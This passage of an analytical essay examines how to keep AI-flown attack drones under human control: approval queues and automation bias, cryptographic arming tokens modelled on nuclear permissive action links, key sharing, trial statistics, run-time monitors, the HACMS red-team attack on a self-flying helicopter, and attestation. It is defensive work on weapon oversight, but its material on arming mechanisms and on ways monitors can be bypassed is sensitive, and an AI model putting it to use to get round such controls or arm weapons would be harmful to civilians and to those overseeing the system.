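Mapping would need far fewer people than approving every strike. If the invented force divided its box into 200 cells of one square kilometre and spent a minute on each, one officer could map the whole box in three hours and 20 minutes, and four could renew the map every hour.

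Maps go out of date, however. A car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour crosses a one-kilometre cell in 90 seconds, so an hourly rating is reliable only where something keeps civilians out, such as a closed road or an evacuation. Soldiers move too. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian and Ukrainian positions as intermixed across the kill zone, with no continuous front line. In March 2026, Ukrainian armoured vehicles got 19 kilometres behind previously observed Russian positions. A cell in a box 20 kilometres long could therefore hold only enemy tanks in the morning and friendly ones by the afternoon.

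Carey acknowledges the problem and calls keeping the ratings right as the battle moves "the real work". He expects AI to become better than people at rating cells in real time, and would let it draft the maps for people to adopt or reject. But a better map at headquarters does not help a drone that has lost its link. If ratings last an hour and nobody can send new ones, a drone on a six-hour mission loses its permission to attack after the first hour. The invented force could work around this limit by launching its 1,000 drones in six hourly batches of about 167, each with the latest map. Each drone would have only an hour to find a target, but its information would never be more than an hour old.

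### 500 requests in ten minutes

Suppose instead that the link holds, and that the invented drones ask for approval before every attack. They send 500 requests in ten minutes, and an operator needs 60 seconds to judge one properly:

operators needed = 500 requests × 60 seconds ÷ 600 seconds = 50

If the force has only ten operators, they have 6,000 seconds between them in the ten minutes, or 12 seconds for each of the 500 requests. If they take a full minute per request, they answer 100 in the ten minutes and need another 40 minutes for the remaining 400, by which time a vehicle could have driven out of the box.

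Fifty operators are enough only if the requests arrive evenly and nobody takes a break. If half the requests came in the first two minutes, it would take 125 operators to answer them without delay. The software therefore needs a rule for unanswered requests. The safe choice is to treat silence as a lost link and keep the drone in track-only mode. If silence counted as consent, more attacks would go ahead without human review as operators became more overloaded.

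Psychologists call the tendency to follow automated advice too readily "automation bias". In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave volunteers a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer aid that was usually but not always right. Volunteers with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed some of its wrong advice when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

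In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found automation bias in experts as well as novices and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. They also found that people checked automated systems less carefully when other tasks competed for their attention, as would happen to an operator with a queue of requests.

These experiments did not involve approving strikes against a 12-second limit, so we can't take an error rate for the invented force from them. With the recogniser from the earlier example, about three in ten of the 500 requests, or roughly 150, would concern a vehicle that is not armoured. As an illustration, if operators caught nine in ten of these mistakes with a full minute but only half with 12 seconds, the number of requests they wrongly approved would rise from 15 to 75.

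Twelve seconds may be enough for a person to see that a supposed tank is a bus. Carey therefore goes a little too far in thinking that approval within seconds is hardly judgement at all and often amounts to "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature." But twelve seconds is not enough to find out whether the building beside a real tank is a clinic, and the force needs a person for that kind of question.

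Cutting the number of requests could help the force more than hurrying its operators. In the earlier example, the recogniser flagged 27 vehicles in the whole box. If 18 or 19 drones each reported all of them, that alone would produce about 500 requests. Software that merged the duplicates would leave 27 decisions, which three operators could make within ten minutes at a minute each. The merging has to be accurate, because if the software merged reports of a tank with reports of the truck driving beside it, it could apply the tank's approval to the truck.

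## Arming locks and cryptographic authorisation

An arming lock is a hardware backup for the constraint monitor and the permission states, which exist only in software. Nuclear weapons have had coded locks since the 1960s, and shells and missiles have long carried a simpler device that prevents accidents. The invented force needs a lock that both requires a code and prevents accidents on a cheap drone, sometimes without a radio link.

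### The always/never rule

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never otherwise. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". The two requirements conflict because every barrier against an unwanted explosion is another part that can fail when the president gives the order. In *Always/Never*, a documentary by Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, "never" covers accidents, faulty equipment, human mistakes and malicious intent.

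The permissive action link (PAL) is mainly a defence against malicious or disobedient people. Around 1960, members of Congress touring NATO bases found an aircraft ready for take-off, carrying American nuclear bombs, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine, who said he would shoot the pilot for trying to leave without permission. Engineers at Sandia then developed coded locks as fast as they could. Stein and Feaver (1987), in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons*, describe the locks as a technological solution to the danger that terrorists, allies or battlefield commanders might use a weapon without authority.

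The earliest versions were three-digit combination locks. Later ones take codes of up to 12 digits, sit deep inside the weapon and disable it after too many wrong attempts. Some weapons also have controls outside the warhead. For example, crews of land-based missiles cannot launch without a code from higher authority.

An arming code restrains people only until they receive it. War on the Rocks points out that American safeguards apply mainly before the president authorises an attack, and argues that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike. The invented force's tokens are valid only for a specified place, time and target type, so that some control remains after the commander consents.

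### Strong links and weak links

PALs give little protection against fire, lightning and crashes, so American nuclear weapons also have strong links and weak links. A barrier around the parts needed for detonation keeps out stray electrical energy, and a strong link is a gate in that barrier. It opens only for one pattern of long and short pulses, which engineers choose because lightning or a short circuit would not produce it. A wrong pattern makes the gate lock up.

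Modern weapons have two strong links. One needs a pattern that shows human intent, which a person must enter because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The other opens only when the weapon senses the flight path of a real attack.

A weak link is a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. In a fire, it should fail before the heat can damage the strong links, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, compares this to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel head does.

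Accidents led to this design. In 1964 a bomber caught fire in an accident on an icy runway, and its bombs went from extreme cold to intense heat, a combination their designers had not anticipated. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 then spread radioactive material over wide areas. Two months after the Greenland crash, officials required that the chance of an unintended nuclear explosion be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in any single accident.

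Nobody can test one part thoroughly enough to prove a failure rate of one in a million. Wolfgang estimates that this would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than the laboratories would ever build for the weapons themselves. They therefore put two independent links in series, each with a failure rate of at most one in 1,000:

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

The multiplication is valid only if no single cause can defeat both links, which is why each has its own pattern. The invented force's lock should also be independent of the AI pilot. If both ran on the same computer, one bad update could disable both.

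### Safe-and-arm devices in conventional weapons

Conventional munitions also need protection against accidents. *Safety and Arming Device Design Principles* (Fowler, 1999) defines a safe-and-arm device as one that keeps a munition from arming during shipping, handling and storage, and arms it after sensing a set of conditions. For an artillery shell, these conditions can be the shock of firing and the spin that follows, because a shell that falls off a truck is unlikely to experience both.

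Fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on a single safety mechanism, according to *Proving Fuze Safety* (Redington, 2024). The requirement for two independent signs of launch came in the Second World War. Redington, who works in the US Army's fuze division, writes that most such requirements exist because soldiers and civilians died.

Small drones are harder to protect with a lock that senses launch acceleration, because they take off gently and a soldier who drops one may jolt it more than a normal launch would. One answer is to monitor the whole pattern of movement. According to NextGen Defense, the Emirati company EDGE has built an electronic device that tracks acceleration, rotation and flight behaviour before it permits arming.

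Fuze engineers already distrust software in a way that suits AI-flown weapons. Redington explains that they can calculate risk as if the software will always fail, provided that the hardware around it keeps the total risk low enough. They also want the fuze to sense the launch directly. *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* rejects a design in which the fuze relies on the weapon's guidance computer to detect acceleration. Fowler adds that the device should stand alone, because combining it with other functions forces compromises and draws attention away from safety. By the same reasoning, the invented force's lock should not depend on the AI pilot to report that the drone has taken off.

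Failure limits set per weapon can also allow more accidents than they seem to when a factory builds 1,000 weapons a day. The American limit for arming before launch is one in a million, which would allow the invented force about one case every 1,000 days. Between launch and a safe distance from the crew, the limit is one in 1,000, so the drones could meet the standard even if one a day armed too close to the crew. Arming alone does not cause an explosion, but a stricter limit would make sense for a force that size.

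A safe-and-arm device does not check who launched the weapon. If an enemy captures a shell and has a gun that fits it, the device will arm the shell for him as well.

### A lock for the example force

The invented force could combine these ideas in five steps.

1. The factory installs headquarters' public key in the lock, gives the drone its own private key, and ships the drone with the lock closed.
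2. The commander approves the mission, and headquarters signs a token for each drone.
3. A separate chip in the lock checks the signature and then every limit in the token.
4. If all the checks succeed, the chip completes its part of the arming circuit. The safe-and-arm device controls the rest, so the warhead arms only if both allow it.
5. The lock closes again when the token expires, or when the drone breaks off an attack.

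A token for one drone might look like this:

```
weapon:         drone 48213
area:           the 20 by 10 km box
valid:          06:00 to 12:00
target type:    armoured vehicle
one-use number: 7305118
signed by:      headquarters
```

The one-use number prevents replay, in which someone records a valid message and sends it again. The lock stores each number it has accepted and rejects any repeat. A drone that arms, loses its target and climbs away therefore needs a new token before another dive. This is a sensible precaution when the link works, but if the link fails, the drone can't make a second attempt unless the force loaded two tokens before launch.

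The chip can check some of these limits by itself, but for others it needs information from elsewhere.

| Limit in the token | What the chip compares it with | Does this depend on the drone's AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | The serial number in the lock | No |
| Time | The lock's own clock | No |
| One-use number | The numbers it has already accepted | No |
| Area | The drone's position | Yes, unless the lock has its own navigation receiver |
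| Target type | The target recogniser's label | Yes |

A second navigation receiver would protect against a faulty AI pilot, but jamming would probably affect both receivers. The clock is more dependable, so time is the best limit to fall back on when everything else is in doubt. The order also has to specify whether 12:00 is the last moment to arm or the last moment to strike, since a drone could start its dive ten seconds before noon and hit after it.

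The best-documented design for a separate chip is in a patent belonging to Draper, an American engineering laboratory. *Cryptographic system for secure command and control of remotely controlled devices* (Weinstein, Zagami and Weader, 2021) divides the work among at least three small processors. One handles the secret keys, another handles the radio, and a third sits between them and lets a command through only if it is authentic. A fault in the software that handles radio messages therefore does not directly expose the keys.

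Loading the token before launch breaks the nuclear rule that a weapon may not store the signal that shows human intent. A drone that has to attack without a link must carry its commander's consent on board. After launch, protection against a wrong attack comes from the limits in the token, the safe-and-arm device and the drone's other software. Headquarters could follow the nuclear rule more closely by sending the token only after an operator had seen the target, but jamming could then prevent every attack.

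### What a valid token proves

A valid signature shows that someone with headquarters' private key approved an attack within certain limits, but not that the target is correct. A token for "armoured vehicle" would unlock the warhead for all 27 vehicles that the recogniser reported in the earlier example, including the eight it mislabelled.

Headquarters could narrow its consent by sending the token late and limiting it to one target. An operator would approve a picture of a vehicle and sign a token tied to the drone's current track of that vehicle. If the drone lost the track, the token would lapse. Investigators could later establish which picture the operator had approved. But the lock would still rely on the tracking software to stay on the same vehicle, and the operator might have mistaken an ambulance for a troop carrier.

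A signature does not prove that anybody thought about the decision. If a computer at headquarters automatically signed a token for every request, the signatures would be just as valid. To require a human act, the force could keep the private key on a card that signs only when its holder inserts it and presses a button. That would be practical for one mission order covering 1,000 drones, but much less so for 500 separate requests in ten minutes.

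The lock also does not check whether the limits are sensible, so a token valid for a whole country and a whole year would pass. The designers could build a maximum duration into the chip, for example by making it reject any token that lasts longer than 12 hours. Commanders would then have to renew their consent at least twice a day, even when they were busy.

### One, two or three key holders

If one person holds the only key, the force depends on that person being reachable and on nobody stealing the key. Requiring two people makes theft harder, but it also raises the chance that a legitimate order won't get through.

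US Strategic Command's nuclear planners measure that risk using the probability that crews will receive a valid order and complete every step needed to carry it out, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026).

Suppose each of the invented force's key holders is reachable 90% of the time, independently of the others. Approval by both of two holders gets through 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. If any two of three holders are enough, the order gets through when all three are reachable or when exactly one is missing, which can happen in three ways:

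0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%

The same formula applies to theft. If a thief has a 1% chance of stealing each key over a year, the chance of stealing at least two of three is:

0.01³ + 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 = about 0.03%

| Who must approve | Order gets through | Thief can sign tokens | If the force loses one key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One holder | 90% | 1% | Nobody can sign |
| Two of two | 81% | 0.01% | Nobody can sign |
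| Two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% | The other two can still sign |

A two-of-three rule is clearly the best of the three choices for the invented force. It is better than a single holder on every count. Compared with two of two, it triples a very small risk of theft but cuts the share of blocked orders from 19% to under 3%.

But these figures assume that the holders are independent. Suppose half of each holder's 10% of unreachable time comes from a shared relay failing and cutting off all three at once. At least two of the three can then be reached about 94% of the time, instead of 97.2%. Theft is more sensitive to shared causes. If there is a one in 1,000 chance of a single break-in that yields all three keys, and each key's total risk of theft stays at 1%, the thief's chance of success rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Keeping the keys in different buildings, on different kinds of equipment,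 could therefore do more good than adding a fourth holder.

The simplest way to require approval from two of three people is to put three public keys in the lock and demand two valid signatures. Cryptographers can also split one private key into shares. In the line y = 7 + 3x, for example, the secret is 7, the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. The three holders each get one point on the line: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single point is consistent with any secret. Real systems do this with enormous numbers. For drones, separate signatures are probably better because they show which two people approved, and nobody has to reassemble the secret in one place.

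A second approver can catch mistakes only if she understands what she is approving. The Department of Defense requires at least two people whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action by the other. If two people had to judge each of the 500 requests in the earlier example, the force would need 100 operators instead of 50. Two-person approval is therefore better suited to the mission order than to individual strikes. It does not prevent two key holders from misusing their keys together.

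### Loading keys and losing drones

Headquarters' public key is not secret, but the factory has to install the right one. If someone replaced it on the production line, a day's output of 1,000 drones would accept tokens from someone other than headquarters. Each lock should therefore report the keys it holds, so that inspectors who don't work for the factory can compare them with headquarters' list before the drones leave.

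Weinstein and colleagues would keep the most sensitive keys out of the factory. Their weapons hold no operational keys while in storage. Just before launch, a control unit reads an identifier on the outside of the weapon, looks up its public key and creates a key for that mission alone. The unit encrypts the mission key so that only that weapon can read it, then loads it into the weapon. Someone who stole a truckload of the hypothetical drones on the way to the front would therefore get no keys for an attack.

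Keys also need protection after launch, because some drones will crash or fail to explode and be captured by the enemy. In the patent, the weapon can move its mission key during flight into memory that loses its contents when the power fails, and erase the permanent copy. The weapon and its controller also change their working key after a set number of messages, so each key protects only a few commands.

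The invented lock holds only the public half of headquarters' key, so an enemy who took the lock apart would find nothing he could use to sign tokens for the rest of the force. He might recover that drone's own private key and forge records in its name, but headquarters could remove that key from its register.

Some nuclear weapons also destroy their own critical parts automatically when they detect tampering. This feature would be expensive on a cheap drone and would protect much less, because a captured drone still contains explosive material with or without an electronic lock.

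### Revoking a token or a key

A commander may want to withdraw consent because refugees have entered the box or a ceasefire has begun. Headquarters can send a signed cancellation if the drone still has a link. Without a link, the cancellation can't reach the lock, so a six-hour token cancelled after one hour stays valid for another five. The software's 30-minute limit on lost contact should stop the drone much sooner, but the lock is there in case the software fails.

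Shorter tokens reduce this delay. If each token lasts an hour, a cut-off drone loses its authority within an hour. But a six-hour mission then needs five renewals after the first token. If each renewal has a 90% chance of arriving and the drone cannot make up for a missed one, the chance that it keeps its authority throughout is:

0.9⁵ = 59%

About four in ten drones would stop attacking at some point even though the commander still wanted them to continue. As with Carey's maps, the right length depends mostly on how quickly civilians could enter the area.

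A stolen headquarters key would be far more serious, because the thief could sign tokens for every drone. If the force could replace keys only at the factory, existing drones would stay vulnerable until they were lost. If each had a one-in-ten chance of being lost each day, about 35% would still be in the force after ten days. If crews loaded keys at launch, they could protect every drone on the ground as soon as they received a new key. Each lock could also hold a reserve public key. Headquarters would store the matching private key elsewhere and use it only to cancel the main key.

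Automatically expiring keys limit the damage from an undetected theft. Weinstein and colleagues warn that expiring keys have caused problems for conventional ordnance, because a weapon becomes useless if its keys expire in storage. This is less of a problem for the invented force because its drones rarely last long. At the same daily loss rate, only about one in 550 would outlast a 60-day key. A country that stockpiled drones for years before a war would need a way to renew their keys.

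### Cost and commanders' fear of failure

The price of the lock is unlikely to be decisive. A lock that added $50 to each drone would raise the price of a $2,300 drone by about 2% and that of a $50,000 one by 0.1%. The invented force would pay $50,000 a day, or about $18 million a year. But the factory would also need 1,000 more chips a day, and a shortage of chips would stop production, just as a shortage of motors would. Small weapons also have little space or power to spare, which is one reason Weinstein and colleagues consider existing military encryption devices unsuitable for them.

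Commanders have more reason to fear a lock that fails in battle. Fowler notes that making a safe-and-arm device safer does not normally make it more reliable, and gives a reliability target of up to 99.5%. If the lock were also 99.5% reliable, about ten of every 1,000 drones that reached a target would fail to arm, instead of five.

Missing approvals could stop far more attacks than faulty chips. If each attack needed new approval from both key holders, about 190 of 1,000 would fail because a holder was out of reach. A force concerned about reliability should therefore focus on getting approval tokens to the drones, for example by loading them before launch or giving a third person a key.

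The American armed forces had the same fear about PALs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the defence secretary learned that many tactical nuclear weapons still had no PALs, and installing the rest took two more years. The navy largely went without PALs at sea, partly because communication with submarines was difficult. It relied on launch procedures that involved much of the crew, and added a coded control to its submarines only later.

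People can also defeat the purpose of a lock without breaking it. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, reported that the launch code for American land-based missiles had long been 00000000. Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objects that this story confuses PALs with a separate system of use controls. Whichever system used the code, the invented force could face a similar problem. If units feared that tokens would arrive too late, they would press for tokens so broad and long-lasting that the lock hardly restricted anything.

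The American military was eventually persuaded to accept PALs because they gave it more freedom. It could spread out locked weapons in a crisis, making them harder to destroy, and still control their use. The same argument could appeal to drone commanders, who could leave locked drones in containers near the front, or with an ally, with less worry that someone else would launch them.

For most attack drones, the lock should stay closed when there is doubt. A drone that wrongly refuses to arm wastes a few thousand dollars and a chance to hit a tank, whereas one that wrongly arms may kill civilians. The balance is different for a drone that defends a base against incoming missiles, because the people it protects could die if it refuses to arm. Such a drone might carry a long-lasting token that covers only airborne targets close to the base.

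### Locks in service, in testing and on paper

Permissive action links (PALs) have been in service on nuclear weapons for decades, and safe-and-arm devices are standard in conventional munitions. Electronic safe-and-arm devices are now spreading to small attack drones. When the Pentagon chose its preferred warheads for one-way drones in 2026, evaluators examined submissions from 17 vendors and checked how they worked with various electronic safe-and-arm devices, according to Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon reveals preferred munitions for one-way attack drones*. In November the American company Vector introduced an attack drone that comes with such a device and a remote control (Terrill (2026), in *Vector introduces ready-to-go one-way attack drone*). The launch is not evidence that a military uses the drone, and the remote control suggests that a person still plays a large part in operating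 it.

The Army's own device, HEX, recognises which warhead a soldier has attached, adjusts its safety settings, and arms in a fixed sequence. Barth (2026), in *Drone Dominance ‘R’ Us*, reports a successful test in the spring, with more tests to follow.

HEX follows the U.S. Army's *Design Standard for Picatinny Common Lethality Integration Kit (CLIK)* (2025), which lets soldiers fit different warheads to different drones. An operator selects a warhead through software, then arms and fires it with physical switches. The warhead counts as armed only when the software has activated it, the Arm signal is on and its own safety mechanisms are armed. This gives a person a direct role in arming, but a switch alone cannot be used to verify who pressed it or whether that person had authority. The standard leaves the network connection for the Arm and Fire signals to a future version. The Army intended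 to move the system out of development in 2027, according to its *Picatinny Arsenal hosts Picatinny CLIK Industry Day to advance UAS payload integration*.

| Lock | What it protects against | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive action link | Unauthorised use | In service on nuclear weapons |
| Safe-and-arm device | Accidental arming | In service on conventional munitions; electronic versions on sale for attack drones |
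| HEX | Accidental arming of small drones | In testing in August 2026 |
| Separate Arm and Fire switches under CLIK | Arming or firing by software alone | Published standard |
| Single-mission keys for guided weapons | Forged commands and captured keys | Patent |
| Token limited by weapon, area, time and target type | Use outside the commander's consent | Proposed design for the invented force |

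Weinstein and colleagues cite a 2011 Pentagon instruction that requires certified encryption for the control links of armed drones. Encryption makes it harder for an enemy to send false commands, but it does not require the warhead to check a separate authorisation before it arms.

There is much better public evidence that AI-flown weapons use ordinary safe-and-arm devices than that they use cryptographic arming locks. A military might keep such a lock secret, as the United States has done with many details of the permissive action links (PALs) on its nuclear weapons, so the lack of a public example doesn't prove that nobody has fielded one.

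## Testing whether the constraints hold

Before a commander relies on the monitor, the permission states and the lock, someone has to test the claim that the drone will not engage a target outside its rules under any conditions in which the force will use it. A single failed test can disprove this claim, but testing cannot prove it because the force may use the drone in conditions that nobody has thought of.

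For the invented force, the claim holds only if the constraint monitor applies the rules correctly, no other software can bypass it, and the facts it receives are true. Engineers can prove much about the monitor and its isolation mathematically, but they can only measure in trials how often targets are labeled correctly.

### What 3,000 clean trials can show

Suppose testers run 3,000 trial engagements that fairly represent the war, and the drone makes no wrongful strike. If its true rate of wrongful strikes were 0.1%, the chance of such a clean record would be:

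0.999³⁰⁰⁰ = about 5%

The testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful strikes is below about 0.1%. After any large number of trials without a wrongful strike, this upper limit is about three divided by the number of trials. But at 1,000 engagements a day, a rate of 0.1% means about one wrongful strike a day.

Lowering the limit to one wrongful strike a year would require about 1.1 million clean trials. If each trial used up a drone, the testing would take three years of the factory's entire output. A single wrongful strike in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit to about 0.16%.

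Engineers faced this problem long before AI weapons. Butler and Finelli showed in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, that standard statistical methods require an impractical amount of testing. Models that extrapolate from a program's improving record did not solve the problem. Littlewood concludes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest". An army might accept a failure rate of 0.1% if its human crews did worse, but it would have to measure the crews' rate too.

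Making the trials representative is even harder. If one encounter in 100 involves an armoured ambulance, only about 30 of the 3,000 trials would include one. Even if the drones spared the ambulance in all 30, the upper limit on the rate at which they destroy ambulances would be about 10%. With ten such encounters a day, they could destroy one ambulance a day. If testers instead staged 3,000 trials with ambulances and all were clean, the limit would fall to about 0.1%, or one ambulance every 100 days. But testers can stage only the rare cases they think of.

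Neural networks make it harder to judge from trials how a weapon will behave in war. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that performance often drops rapidly outside the training data, sometimes because of changes that a person would consider irrelevant. In their example, engineers train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. As they tune it to pass the European trials, it may get worse in tropical places that were in its training data but not in the trials. The same thing could happen on a single test range. If the invented force's engineers fix each failure and rerun the same 3,000 trials until the drone passes them all, the clean record is weak evidence, and they need fresh trials.

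### A small monitor over an unproven AI pilot

Run-time assurance reduces reliance on trials. Engineers leave the complicated AI pilot unproven and add a small program, called a monitor, that checks the pilot's commands during flight. If a command would take the drone outside its limits, the monitor hands over control to a simple backup. The engineers then have to prove only that the monitor always does this early enough and that the backup can always recover from there.

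Suppose an invented drone flies straight at the edge of its box at 30 metres a second. Its position estimate may be wrong by 100 metres. It takes one second, or 30 metres, to detect the problem and begin a turn, and a turn at a 45-degree bank carries the drone another 92 metres towards the edge. In still air, the monitor therefore has to take over this far from the edge:

100 + 30 + 92 = 222 metres

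If it does, the drone stays in the box whatever the AI pilot commands. An engineer can check this arithmetic in minutes, but nobody can confirm that a neural network will always turn the drone in time by reading the network's millions of numbers.

In an engagement, the drone has an even simpler backup, which is to break off the attack. This loses at most the drone, but the monitor must finish its checks before the drone is too low and fast to pull out of its dive.

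The method works less well for recognising targets. The monitor can get the drone's position from its own receiver, but to check a target's label it would need a second large neural network. A second network, like a second look, helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first, which is unlikely if both learned from the same pictures. Butler and Finelli write that the key assumption behind fault-tolerant software is a similar one, that separately written versions of a program fail independently.

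Run-time assurance also fails if a fault or an attacker lets other software on the drone switch off the monitor or bypass it. DARPA has used a real aircraft to test a way to prevent this.

### The HACMS helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself, and had a red team of professional hackers attack it. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports that in 2013 the team gained enough control of the original version to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere. In February 2017, rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked the rebuilt version in flight. The attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect safe flight. DARPA (2025) writes that the two test pilots on board noticed no difference in flying the new version.

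The test was demanding because the red team had all the code and documentation, and the programme gave it full control of the camera's software at the start, as if an earlier break-in had succeeded. Hackers at the DEF CON security conference later failed to break into a quadcopter built with the same methods, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*.

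The new software relied on seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls which program may use which memory and devices. Researchers had formally verified seL4, meaning they wrote a computer-checked mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. They also proved that no component can gain more access than its designers gave it or change data it has no permission to change.

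Boeing's engineers, who were not specialists in such proofs, used the kernel to divide the helicopter's mission computer into compartments. They first ran the old software unchanged in one sealed compartment, then split it into several with limited connections between them, and finally rewrote the most important parts. The camera software stayed on ordinary Linux, in its own compartment. Commands from the ground could reach the flight computer only through a component that checked whether they were authentic.

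The proofs covered some parts of this design and left others to assumption or ordinary engineering.

| Part | What researchers proved | What they assumed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | The code matches its specification, and components stay within their permissions | The hardware works as expected; leaks through timing were out of scope |
| Start-up | A detailed model of the start-up program sets the permissions correctly | The real program matches the model |
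| Links between components | The generated code for one kind of link is correct | Other kinds of link |
| Commands from the ground | Isolation leaves no route around the authenticity check | The encryption is strong and correctly written; jamming was out of scope |
| Whole aircraft | No complete proof | An informal argument connects the parts |

Kathleen Fisher, who started the programme, writes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that researchers proved system-wide security properties, including that the vehicle would act on authenticated messages it received. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* is more cautious and calls the connection to a high-level security analysis informal. The more cautious account is the better guide for anyone who wants to copy the method, because the informal steps can still contain mistakes.

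*UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) points out that HACMS also did not consider commands that look harmless but cause a failure. In the invented force, a correctly signed order with the wrong coordinates for the box would pass an authenticity check.

HACMS is still the best public evidence that engineers can keep a monitor out of reach of other software. In the invented drone, the AI pilot and the constraint monitor could run in separate compartments, and the AI pilot could reach the arming lock only through the monitor. Collins Aerospace (2025) took a step in this direction in its work for DARPA. It reports running existing software for groups of drones, without modification, in a compartment on seL4 that controlled everything going in and out. The software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware.

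But the helicopter could fly safely without trusting its camera, which was the weakest part of the system. A hijacked camera could at most send false data to a component that checked it. The invented drone finds its targets with its camera, so it can't avoid relying on the camera as the helicopter did.

### Why proofs stop at the target recogniser

*Formally Verified Software in the Real World* says the HACMS method gives diminishing returns when safety depends on trusted components that are too many or too large. A target recogniser is both large and hard to break into parts. In a common neural network design, each unit either passes its signal on or blocks it. A hundred such units can combine in 2¹⁰⁰ ways, a 31-digit number, and a recogniser has far more than a hundred. Proof software can rule out many combinations at once, so it can answer narrow questions about small networks. It might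 show that changing every pixel's brightness by up to 1% cannot change the label on one particular picture of a tank. That proof would not apply to a picture of a different tank.

A more basic difficulty is that a proof needs an exact statement to prove. The specification of seL4 defines what each operation may do, but nobody can write a similar definition of an armoured vehicle in terms of pixels. Better proof tools would make large networks easier to verify but would not supply that definition. The invented force could prove that its monitor never allows an attack on anything labelled "bus", but not that its drones never attack a bus, because the network could label a bus as something else.

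### Scoring a weapon's readiness

A commander also has to judge whether a drone is fit for a particular mission. Ronald Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, is developing scores for this with partners at Penn State and Lockheed Martin, with DARPA funding. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues call the scores Autonomous Readiness Levels in *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*. For each of the Pentagon's five principles for responsible AI, a weapon gets a number for legal compliance and an optional letter for ethics.

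On the principle of responsibility, 0 means the proposed use is illegal and 1 means it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers are percentage improvements on that minimum. The letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires. For example, "A" stands for "double intention", which means deliberately reducing civilian harm as far as possible, even when this hinders the mission.

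To calculate the score, evaluators start from the claim that the weapon acts ethically, which they cannot test directly. They split it into smaller and smaller claims until each one matches something they can observe. A simulator then generates many variants of a mission, in this example the governor's attack on a convoy near a hospital and a taxi. The score combines the ethical difficulty of the mission, the capabilities in the weapon's design and its behaviour in the simulation.

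The simulator would record separately what the weapon sensed, how it interpreted the scene and how it decided whether to engage. These records are more useful than a count of bad strikes because they can reveal when a drone avoided hitting the taxi only by luck. A drone that never detected the taxi may well hit the next one.

Scoring each mission separately makes sense, since a drone may be fit for open country and unfit for a town. But a single score can hide a rare disaster. A drone that does very well in 999 variants of a mission and bombs a hospital in the last one could outscore a drone that is adequate in all 1,000. The commander should see the worst results as well as the score.

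A simulator could run a million variants without using up a drone, which largely solves the problem of getting enough trials. But the results would describe only the simulated world, and real smoke, mud and camouflage may confuse the recogniser in ways the simulator leaves out. Arkin and colleagues describe a method still under development and do not give scores for any actual weapon.

### Attestation and retesting

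Good test results are useful only if the drones in the field run the software that passed. Attestation lets headquarters check this remotely. When the drone starts up, a small program fixed in one of its chips calculates the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on. The chip then uses the drone's private key to sign the list of hashes along with a random number that headquarters has just sent. The random number prevents anyone from passing off an old report as new. Headquarters could refuse to issue an arming token until the list matches the tested version.

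The list should cover data as well as programs. A monitor with the right code but last week's list of clinics differs from the version that passed the tests. If a shortage forces the factory to switch to an untested camera from another supplier, the drone will also differ from the tested version, because its software will receive different pictures even though the software's hashes stay the same. The factory therefore has to record the parts in each drone too.

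Anyone relying on attestation also has to trust the chip, the key and the first program, all of which come from the factory. Attestation covers only what the drone loaded at start-up, so engineers need other measures, such as the isolation in HACMS, to protect against changes during flight.

An updated recogniser is a different network, so the old one's 3,000 clean trials are only indirect evidence about it. If the test range can run 100 trials a day, repeating them takes 30 days, and in that time the factory builds another 30,000 drones with the old version. If the update corrects a dangerous mistake, the delay could cause more wrongful strikes than releasing the update after a shorter test would.

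Engineers can save time by comparing the old and new versions directly. Suppose they run both on 100,000 recorded images, and the labels differ on 300. At a minute each, one person can review them in five hours. This shows whether the update has broken something that used to work, but it misses mistakes that both versions make. A sensible rule for the invented force would be to release small corrections after this comparison and a short set of new trials, and to require the full 3,000 trials for larger changes.

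If the monitor is separate from the recogniser, engineers can change the recogniser without invalidating the proofs about the monitor's logic and isolation. When they change verified software, they would like to redo only the affected part of the proof. PROVERS, the DARPA programme behind the seL4 drone simulation, aims to let ordinary software developers do this, according to Collins Aerospace (2024).

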